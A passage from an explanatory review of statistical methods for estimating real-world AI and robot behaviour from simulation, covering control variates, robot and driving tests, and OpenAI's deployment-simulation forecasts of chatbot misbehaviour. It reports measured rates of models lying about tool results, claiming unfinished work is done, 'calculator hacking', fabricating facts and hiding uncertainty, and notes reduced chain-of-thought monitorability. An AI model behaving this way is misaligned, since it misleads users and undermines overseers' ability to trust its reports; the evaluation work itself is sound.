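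The correction helps only if the gaps vary less than the real scores do. When the real and simulated scores have equal spreads, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Below that, the team would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* gives two examples in which using predictions increased the number of hand-labelled data points needed for a significant result. In a study of deforestation, the number rose from 35 to 40 because the prediction model was crude. In a study of proteins, the model was good, but the number rose from 652 to 869 because the researchers used only 1,000 extra predictions.

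### Weighting the simulator by its correlation

A team can avoid most of that loss by giving the simulator less weight when it predicts reality poorly. This is the method of *control variates*, in which a cheap measurement that correlates with a costly one reduces the uncertainty of the costly one's average. With a weight *β*, the estimate is

average of *Y* over the pairs + *β* × (average of *S* over the extra simulations − average of *S* over the pairs)

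A weight of 1 gives the bias-corrected estimate, and a weight of 0 gives the plain average of the real trials. The variance is

*σ*_Y²/*n* − 2*βrσ*_Y*σ*_S/*n* + *β*²*σ*_S²(1/*n* + 1/*N*)

This is a quadratic in *β*, with its minimum at

*β* = [*N*/(*n* + *N*)] × *rσ*_Y/*σ*_S

Putting this weight back into the formula gives the smallest variance the method can reach, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive for tests of cars and robots:

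(*σ*_Y²/*n*) × [1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)]

The part before the bracket is the variance from the real trials alone. Dividing *n* by the bracket therefore gives the number of real trials that would give the same precision without simulation. The table shows this number for 100 pairs, assuming equal spreads in the second column.

| Correlation | Weight fixed at 1, 1,000 extra simulations | Best weight, 1,000 extra simulations | Best weight, unlimited simulations |
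|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 333 | 379 | 526 |
| 0.7 | 143 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 109 | 110 |
| 0 | 48 | 100 | 100 |

The 1,000 simulations are worth 279 extra real trials at a correlation of 0.9, but only nine at 0.3, where running a million more simulations would add the equivalent of only one more real trial. The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a simulator that looks moderately good may save very few real trials. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that, with plentiful simulations, the number of real trials needed falls by about *r*² × 100%.

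### Tests of Sim2Val

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Nvidia, tried the method on recorded drives. A simulator rebuilt each drive from its sensor logs, and the same driving program controlled the car in both the real drive and the simulated one. They had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations for curvy roads. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the middle of its lane.

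The real and simulated scores had correlations above 0.9, and the method cut the variance by 69.5% to 82.9%. The largest cut was for the closest distance at intersections, where matching the precision of the 138 pairs would have taken 807 real drives. With 781 extra simulations, even a perfect simulator could have cut that variance by only 85%, because the simulated average would still be somewhat uncertain. Running more simulations would therefore have reduced the variance more than improving the graphics.

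The estimate also changed, from 10.6 to 9.6, because other vehicles came closer, on average, in the extra simulations than in the paired ones. With only 138 pairs, that shift could easily be chance. It could also mean that the extra drives came from busier roads, and then the method would have added error instead of removing it. The variance formula can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and nobody knows the true average.

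The method barely helped on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot kept to a commanded velocity over two seconds, in 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. They then trained a small neural network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, and used its predictions in place of the raw simulated scores. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the 50 training pairs could no longer count towards the estimate, so its variance was only about 6% lower than with the 200 real trials alone.

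The researchers say it would have taken 38% more real tests to get such a reduction without simulation. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is equivalent to adding about 13 tests to the 200. The 38% figure appears to leave out the tests used for training. If a team can train the network on other data, as Luo and colleagues also did with simulated traffic, it can use all its pairs for the estimate.

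In that traffic experiment, open-loop scores were easier to obtain than closed-loop simulations. For scenes near long vehicles, combining the two gave the same precision with 350 closed-loop runs as 715 would have given alone, and 303 were enough with a trained network. The method needs only a correlation between the two measurements, so open-loop scores can be useful even where they are poor substitutes for closed-loop ones. *X4Val* (2026) extends the idea by training predictors on the car's front-camera image, speed and acceleration.

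### Tests of SureSim

Badithela and colleagues call their version of bias correction SureSim. They tested it with a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and place them on a plate or in a box. Each estimate used 60 pairs drawn at random. The extra simulations used up to 2,100 objects from a public library of 3D models.

Pairing each real attempt with only one simulated attempt would have kept the correlation low because of chance. The control programs make some random choices, and a grasp can fail because an object lies a centimetre too far to the left. The researchers therefore used the same random seed in both halves of each pair, so that the program drew the same random numbers. They also ran each simulated twin from 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square around the real one and averaged the scores. This removes much of the chance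 variation from *S* without more real trials, though the variation in *Y* remains.

| Program tested | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of gaps | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained on one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| *π*₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| *π*₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

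The last two rows are for the same general-purpose program, *π*₀, in the same simulator. Leaving out the hardest starting position raised its average real score to 98%, and the correlation disappeared because the scores of a system that nearly always succeeds have little variation for any simulator to predict.

The savings in real trials are smaller than the variances suggest. In the first row, the variance of the gaps is about half that of the real scores, which would save almost half the real trials in a very large sample. SureSim saved about half that many. Its intervals have a guarantee that holds for any number of trials, and meeting that guarantee uses up part of the potential saving.

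To compute such an interval, the researchers imagine a gambler who bets on every trial that a candidate value for the average is wrong. If the candidate is right, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The 90% interval consists of all the candidates against which the gambler has not multiplied the stake by ten. The calculation's only assumption about the scores is that they lie between fixed limits. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with a version of this bet whose interval stays valid even if the team checks it after every trial and stops once it is narrow enough.

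### Intervals that are too narrow

A 95% interval should contain the true average in at least 95% of repeated studies. Badithela and colleagues checked this on artificial data with a known true average, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 extra simulated scores. The intervals from their method, SureSim, met this standard in every test. Intervals from the control-variate method of Luo and colleagues sometimes fell short of it, and the shortfall grew with the number of simulated scores. They fell short in the same conditions in which they were narrower than SureSim's.

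The problem comes from the weight *β*, which depends on a correlation that the team has to estimate from the same few pairs it uses for the average. Luo and colleagues show that using the true best weight never does worse than using real trials alone, but this guarantee doesn't cover an estimated weight. They acknowledge that reusing the pairs introduces a very small bias and suggest estimating the weight on separate data.

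Mani and colleagues calculated exactly when the method beats the plain average of *n* real trials. With normally distributed scores and unlimited simulations, the correlation must be larger than 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.10 for 100. For the 200 pairs from the four-legged robot, the threshold is 0.071 and the measured correlation was 0.073, so using the simulator was about as likely to make the estimate worse as to improve it. The usual formula for the standard error can't be used to detect this problem, because it always gives a smaller number than the formula for real trials alone. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labelled points and a correlation of 0.81, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

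*Cross-fitting* removes this bias. The team splits the pairs in half, estimates the weight on one half, applies it to the other, swaps the halves and averages the two results. However, this raises the correlation needed to break even to 0.35 for 20 pairs and 0.14 for 100. A team with only 20 pairs and no strong reason to trust its simulator should probably report the real average.

### Planning the number of pairs

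To estimate a success rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a team needs up to 384 real trials. With 1,000 extra simulations, it needs about 102 pairs if the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is 0.9, 231 if it is 0.7, and 359 if it is 0.3.

The team has to guess the correlation in advance, usually from a pilot study, and small pilots give imprecise estimates. A correlation of 0.59 from 60 pairs has a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.73, so the share of real trials saved could be from 16% to 54%. Comparing simulators by their correlations takes even more data. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a figure of several hundred pairs. The standard formula gives a similar result, with about 300 pairs needed for each simulator to tell a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.8 in independent samples.

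If the aim is to detect a gap, the number of pairs depends on how much the gaps vary. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of size *δ* at the 5% significance level, the team needs about

*n* = 7.85 × Var(*Y* − *S*)/*δ*²

If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average gap of 5 points takes 126 pairs, 2 points takes 785, and 1 point takes 3,140. Comparing two systems on unrelated real trials also takes many runs. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each system, far more than the usual 20 to 40.

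To estimate the effect of a changed condition, such as a new tablecloth, Chen and colleagues apply the control-variate formula to the change in scores instead of the scores themselves. The relevant correlation is then between the real effect, *Y*′ − *Y*, and the simulated effect, *S*′ − *S*. It can be low even if the real and simulated scores correlate well. For example, a simulator may correctly predict which objects are hard to grasp but fail to predict which of them become harder to grasp on a patterned cloth.

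### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many scores record only whether an event, such as a collision or a lie, happened. A pair is *discordant* if the event happened in only one half. Suppose a team runs 200 pairs and gets this result.

| | Simulated failure | No simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 12 | 14 |
| No real failure | 4 | 170 |

The system failed in 26 of the 200 real episodes and 16 of the 200 simulated ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Both halves had the same outcome in 182 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the 18 discordant pairs. The system failed only in the real episode in 14 of these and only in the simulated one in the other 4.

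*McNemar's test* calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the true failure rates were equal. Each discordant pair would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eighteen tosses split 14 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so the team has fairly good evidence that the simulator is too easy.

If there had been 110 discordant pairs, split 60 to 50, the gap would still be 5 points. But 110 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time, and the standard error of the gap would be 5.2 points instead of 2.1. The test measures only the balance between the two directions, so a simulator with 55 errors in each direction would pass even though it got 110 of the 200 cases wrong.

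### Rare events

Suppose a chatbot deceives its user in 1% of conversations. The probability that a random sample of 300 conversations contains no deception is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the rate were 0.5%, the probability would be 22%. When a sample of 300 contains no deception, the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval for the rate is zero to 1.2%, which does not exclude a rate of 1%.

More generally, if the rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so *n* clean episodes give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. These episodes must be real, because simulated ones only give a limit on the rate in the simulator.

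Bias correction can mislead when an event is rare. If an event happens in one real episode in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 pairs contains it in the real half. If the simulator also never produces the event, the gap between the real and simulated halves is zero in every such pair. The corrected estimate is then zero, and so is its estimated standard error, because the gaps in the sample did not vary. A team could mistake this for a precise result when it has learned almost nothing. Methods with finite-sample guarantees avoid this problem by allowing for gaps that could have occurred but did not, which makes their intervals wide.

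High correlations are also hard to reach when the event is rare. Chen and colleagues show how to compute the correlation from the event's frequency and the simulator's rates of hits and false alarms. Suppose an event happens in 1% of real episodes and the simulator reproduces it in half of those. If the simulator also produces the event in 0.5% of the other episodes, the correlation is about 0.50, and running many simulations reduces the number of real trials needed by 25%. If it does so in 5% of the other episodes, the correlation drops to 0.20 and the reduction to 4%, even though the simulator matches the real outcome in about 95% of all episodes.

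### A detection threshold for 700,000 conversations

While checking their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 real conversations from after its release for types of misbehaviour that were not on their list. To work out how rare a new type could be and still be found, they assumed that their search would catch any that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

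They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough to count. Dividing the 5% among ten types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in 700,000 conversations.

For events this rare, the number of appearances follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly. A Poisson count with an average of 20 falls below the required ten 0.5% of the time, while one with an average of ten does so nearly half the time. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 0.00286%, roughly one conversation in 35,000.

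The threshold depends much more on how good the search is than on the number of types. Allowing for 100 types instead of ten would raise it only to about 0.0034%, but it would be 0.01% if a behaviour had to appear 50 times before the search found it. There is little evidence that the search works as assumed, since Williams and colleagues could test it on only one known case, and that behaviour was fairly common. Even if the assumption holds, a behaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 28 times per million conversations.

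### Assumptions behind the formulas

These calculations assume that the team drew its episodes at random from deployment and the extra simulations represent the same mix of situations as the pairs. Luo and colleagues warn that companies often collect the drives that seem interesting or dangerous. The SureSim experiments did not fully meet the second assumption, because the extra objects came from a library of 3D models, not the shelf of real ones. With four starting positions, *π*₀ averaged 0.820 on the twins of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, bias correction makes the estimate for the real objects about 5 points too low. Badithela and colleagues say that a proper test would need thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, which don't exist yet.

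The formulas also assume that episodes are independent, but conversations with the same user resemble each other, as do drives on the same road. If a sample has *m* episodes from each user and the correlation between two episodes from the same user is *c*, its effective size is the number of episodes divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*. With 10 conversations from each of 100 users and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 357 independent ones.

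Such mistakes are common in tests of language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Counting every observation four times would make a standard error 50% too small. The usual remedy is to compute the uncertainty from whole groups, such as users, roads or questions, and software such as *evalci* (2026) does this for language-model tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same principle to claims about unfamiliar objects, where the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of attempts.

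The gap measures the simulator's error only if the same system runs in both halves of each pair. The corrected average does not require this. Luo and colleagues allow the simulated scores to come from an earlier version of the driving program, as long as that version is used in both the pairs and the extra runs. But the real scores must come from the system whose average the team wants to know. A gap measured on an older chatbot may not match the new one's, and no formula for the variance includes the resulting error.

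### Tail risks

An average gives little information about the worst cases. Two cars can keep the same average distance from other vehicles even though one occasionally comes within a few centimetres. Luo and colleagues leave measures of the worst cases, such as the average over the worst few percent of drives, to future work. These measures are hard to estimate from their sample of 138 drives, because the worst 1% is only one or two drives.

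Nor does the average gap carry over to extreme episodes, such as a skid on black ice, which the pairs rarely include.

A team can learn more about known dangers by testing them more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose rainy nights make up 2% of a robot's drives, and the robot fails in 10% of those and in 0.1% of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 drives would contain about 20 rainy nights and two failures on them. If half of the 1,000 drives were on rainy nights, the team would see about 50 such failures. It would then weight the two failure rates by how often each condition occurs, 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, which gives an overall failure rate of about 0.3%. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for rare failures of language models.

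Sampling dangerous situations more heavily works only for dangers that the team can recognise in advance. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and the team can't sample it more heavily without knowing what triggers it. If a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, the recorded conversations may contain no situation in which the tool could do harm, in which case a larger sample of them would not reveal the danger.

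## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI calls its method of replaying ChatGPT conversations *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues counted how often a new model misbehaved in the replayed conversations, used the counts to forecast how often it would misbehave after release, and then checked the forecasts against real traffic.

OpenAI researchers published an earlier form of the method in December 2025 under the name *production evaluations*. The company then piloted it on a release in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes the pilot.

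### From recorded conversation to forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from a recent model's traffic. Each drawn message, together with the conversation before it, forms a prefix. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long article, gets one, and then asks where a figure in it came from. If the researchers draw that question, the prefix contains the original request, the old model's summary, and the question, which the candidate model then answers. Software removes names and other identifying details beforehand.

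An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. For each kind on the list, a grader decides whether the final response shows it. The graders in this study were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, an older OpenAI model, each with written instructions for one behaviour. The researchers freeze those instructions, and the share of responses each grader flags becomes the forecast for that behaviour. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations.

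For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The prefixes came from GPT-5.2, the preceding model in the series, and the real rates came from about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

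For these forecasts, the researchers compare two rates measured on different conversations, because GPT-5.4 never answered the GPT-5.2 prefixes in real use. Differences between the conversations therefore do not cancel as they would with matched pairs.

### How close the forecasts came

The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
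|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for the first row. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had returned about three times as often as GPT-5.2, almost exactly as predicted. The simulation was least accurate for the last row, *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, making the prediction 21 times too low.

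OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the GPT-5 series was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested how well their method, deployment simulation, predicts this compared with OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, a test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. That test set covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and *Challenging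 Prompts* in 7 (54%).

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. The test found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change in extremism at any release, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without the extremism cases, replay was right on 9 of the ten remaining large changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Over all 27 changes, replay was right on 20 and Challenging Prompts on 16. The 13 large changes matter most, but nobody can identify them until after the release, so a developer should expect a new replay forecast's accuracy to be closer to 20 in 27.

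The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of category and release, measured on a log scale so that a twofold error counts the same for rare and common behaviours. This number is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the log-scale correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's real rates are used as the forecast.

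### Predicting no change

Repeating the last model's rate therefore makes a demanding baseline, and it costs nothing if the developer already measures real traffic. To compare the two forecasts, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalizes a forecast for making the observed count improbable. If the forecast rate is *p* and graders flag *K* of *N* real responses, the loss is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

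A lower loss is better, and predicting the true rate gives the lowest loss on average. Deployment simulation had a lower loss than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The study therefore does not support the claim that the method is better overall.

A few common behaviours determine that average. Multiplied by 100,000, the loss with simulation was 97 lower for lying about tools, 100 higher for fabricated facts and 57 higher for calculator hacking. All 20 differences add up to a loss 65 higher with simulation, so calculator hacking alone accounts for most of the deficit. The extremism forecast was off by a factor of 3.5 but hardly affected the total, because so few responses contained extremism.

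When error is measured as a factor instead, simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because predicting no change works well when a rate changes little, and a simulation with a constant error will do worse in those categories.

### A registered forecast and two revisions

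The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026 to show that they had not adjusted them to fit the results. They describe this as before GPT-5.4's release, but their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which puts the release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the one-day discrepancy. Either way, they registered before any real traffic from the measurement window existed.

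The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team inspected the real rates until 21 April. The categories, measurement window and tests stayed the same.

After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured deployment simulation. One was a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts too weak. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's real rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the wrong number made the previous-rate forecast look far worse than it was.

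| Forecasts | Average loss against the previous rate | Average loss against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | Worse (*p* = 0.64) | Better (*p* = 0.13) |
| Registered 20 April, results unseen | Better (*p* = 0.20) | Better (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected, results seen | Worse (*p* = 0.66) | Better (*p* = 0.047) |

The *p*-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods forecast equally well, the difference in loss for each category could as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations of signs. In the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts, 24 of the 512 combinations (4.7%) favour simulation at least as strongly as the real data do. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

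Only the March forecasts were made early enough to inform the release, and they had no significant advantage over either baseline. The April update improved the average score, but not every estimate. In the system card, OpenAI had estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. The updated forecast was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than its estimates because other safety systems also operate in ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, since the system card and the later study may not have measured harassment in exactly the same way.

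### Same-model replay

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers needed matched pairs of real and simulated responses. They created these after GPT-5.4's release through *same-model replay*, which means giving the model prefixes from its own conversations. The real half of each pair is GPT-5.4's original response to the user, and the simulated half is its response to the same prefix in the test environment. The model, the user's message and the earlier conversation are the same, so any difference in the rates beyond chance comes from the environment.

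The total error of a forecast then splits into two factors:

forecast rate / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / real rate)

All the rates are for GPT-5.4. The first factor compares two replays in the same environment, so it isolates the effect of changing the prefixes. The second factor is the same-model replay, which isolates the effect of the environment. If the test environment halves the rate of some behaviour and the older prefixes double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast will be exactly right.

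Prefixes can change between models even when people ask for the same things, because GPT-5.2 prefixes also contain GPT-5.2's earlier responses. For example, a user who got a poor first response from GPT-5.2 may send an annoyed second message that GPT-5.4 would never have provoked.

Williams and colleagues found that differences between the test environment and real use caused most of the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem because a web search repeated weeks later may return different results.

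Removing personal details may also make a difference, because the model in the replay sees an edited version of what the user wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the removal may lead graders to mistakenly flag responses for fabricated facts, at rates that may differ between models. The card used deployment simulation for the next release, in April 2026, and warned of "sometimes significant biases", which OpenAI had noticed by comparing GPT-5.4's real responses with its replayed ones.

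The researchers compared overall rates rather than individual pairs, so environment errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They could check this by counting the pairs whose two results differ and comparing that with how often results differ when the same prefix is replayed twice.

Changes in usage mattered less in these releases but were not negligible. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between successive models. Updates to the model's standing instructions may account for some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling prefixes from the last few weeks before a release, because older traffic is less like the traffic after it.

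### Correcting the next forecast with the last model's gap

Before a release, a developer can run same-model replay only on the old model. If the test environment distorts both models in the same way, the old model's gap can correct the new model's forecast:

corrected forecast = new model's simulated rate × (old model's real rate / old model's replayed rate)

This correction is multiplicative, unlike the additive one for robot trials, because the rates range from about 1 to 300 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues did not report such a test, but the rates they published are enough to run one.

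For each release, the paper lists two simulated rates per category. The second is the forecast for the new model. The first is almost certainly the old model's replay of its own traffic, though the paper does not specify which prefixes were used. For instance, GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate is 29.2 in the list where it is the new model and 37.6 where it is the old one, a difference one would expect if the prefixes came from GPT-5.1 in the first case and GPT-5.2 in the second.

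With that reading, harassment and sexual content give the following results, again per 100,000 responses.

| Category and new model | Old model's real/replayed rate | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 1.16 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 70.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 2.06 | 29.2 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 | 1.49 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 | 1.19 | 65.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
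| Sexual content, GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 88.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 110.2 |

For harassment in GPT-5.4, the corrected forecast is 36.5 × 56.0/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. The correction improved the harassment forecast at all three releases because the replay always produced too little harassment. It made the sexual content forecast worse at all three. The replay of GPT-5 had produced too little sexual content, so the correction raised a forecast for GPT-5.1 that was already too high. At the next two releases, the replays of the old models had produced slightly too much, so the correction lowered forecasts that were already too low.

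Across the 27 combinations of content category and release, the correction improved 13 forecasts, worsened 13 and left one unchanged. The next table gives the geometric mean of the error factors, calculated from the rounded published rates.

| Cases | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Previous model's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| 24, without extremism | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.54 |

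Extremism is so rare that its rates depend on a few responses. A rate of 0.8 per 100,000 is about two cases in the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations sampled, and a ratio of two such rates is mostly noise. With extremism excluded, the correction looks mildly useful, with an improvement from 1.60 to 1.49 over 24 cases. But that improvement could easily be chance, and the choice to exclude extremism comes after seeing the results.

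The gain is limited because the corrected forecast equals the old model's real rate multiplied by the simulated change from the old model to the new. It therefore improves on repeating the old rate only if the simulation gets the change roughly right. For harassment in GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a 3% drop, but the real rate rose by 13%. The corrected forecast of 54.4 was more accurate than the raw 36.5 but slightly less accurate than repeating GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0.

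The correction could work better in a stable environment, because it assumes that the gap stays the same. These releases span several months in which the company changed its software. A developer could test the assumption by replaying two or three older models in one unchanged environment and checking whether their gaps agree in each category before applying any of them to a new model.

### A version for outsiders

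Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay *WildChat*, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to OpenAI's models of that time if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final response, and compared the results with the real rates from ChatGPT.

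Estimates from the WildChat replay were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent ChatGPT prefixes. The replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use it to tell common problems from rare ones, but should not rely on it to choose between two similar models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis, covered five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replayed responses at roughly its real frequency, even though the original WildChat conversations predate the behaviour. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal a new model's faults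 even when the original responses don't contain them.

The old conversations are a poor guide to newer uses. About 67% of the sampled ones had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as closest to the work of agents, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They report raw errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. That can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories, perhaps because the raw figures leave out the small adjustment that keeps a count of zero from producing an enormous ratio. Either way, the replay did much worse on these six categories.

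Outsiders also usually can't read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it responds. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. The reasoning may show doubts that the model left out of a confident response.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models by four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary chats may therefore help predict behaviour in extreme situations. However, the researchers also suggest that Petri's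 total scores may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

An OpenAI model may grade other OpenAI models too leniently. The researchers repeated the grading with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A judge from one of the other three developers would have been a better check.

### Traffic, turns and graders

The agreement between forecasts and real rates applies to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The study excluded users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Both the forecasts and the real rates leave out this traffic, so comparing them can't show how the model behaves there. People who choose a temporary chat may do so because the subject is sensitive.

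The simulation also stops after one response. If a model gradually draws a lonely user into depending on it, the earlier replies in the recorded conversation come from the old model, and the new model writes only the next message. Preliminary tests showed no gain from simulating more turns, but Williams and colleagues don't say which categories they checked, so the tests may not settle the matter. Emotional reliance is one of the categories they underestimated most, with an estimated rate of 10.6 per 100,000 and a real rate of 32.1. Simulating only one turn may have contributed to the underestimate, though GPT-5.2's real rate was only 12.6, so something else may have changed between the two models.

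The same graders score both halves of a pair, so some of their mistakes cancel out of the gap, but not out of the rates. If real and replayed responses contain lies at the same rate, and a grader misses half of the lies in each, the measured gap will correctly be zero but the measured rates will be half the true rate. Several of the graders also depend on the chain of thought. A response counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning would appear more honest. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same grader could therefore show a drop in misbehaviour between two such models even if there was none.

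The method may also be less accurate when people start using a model in new ways. All the forecasts were for successive versions of one chatbot whose users mostly kept asking for the same kinds of help. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

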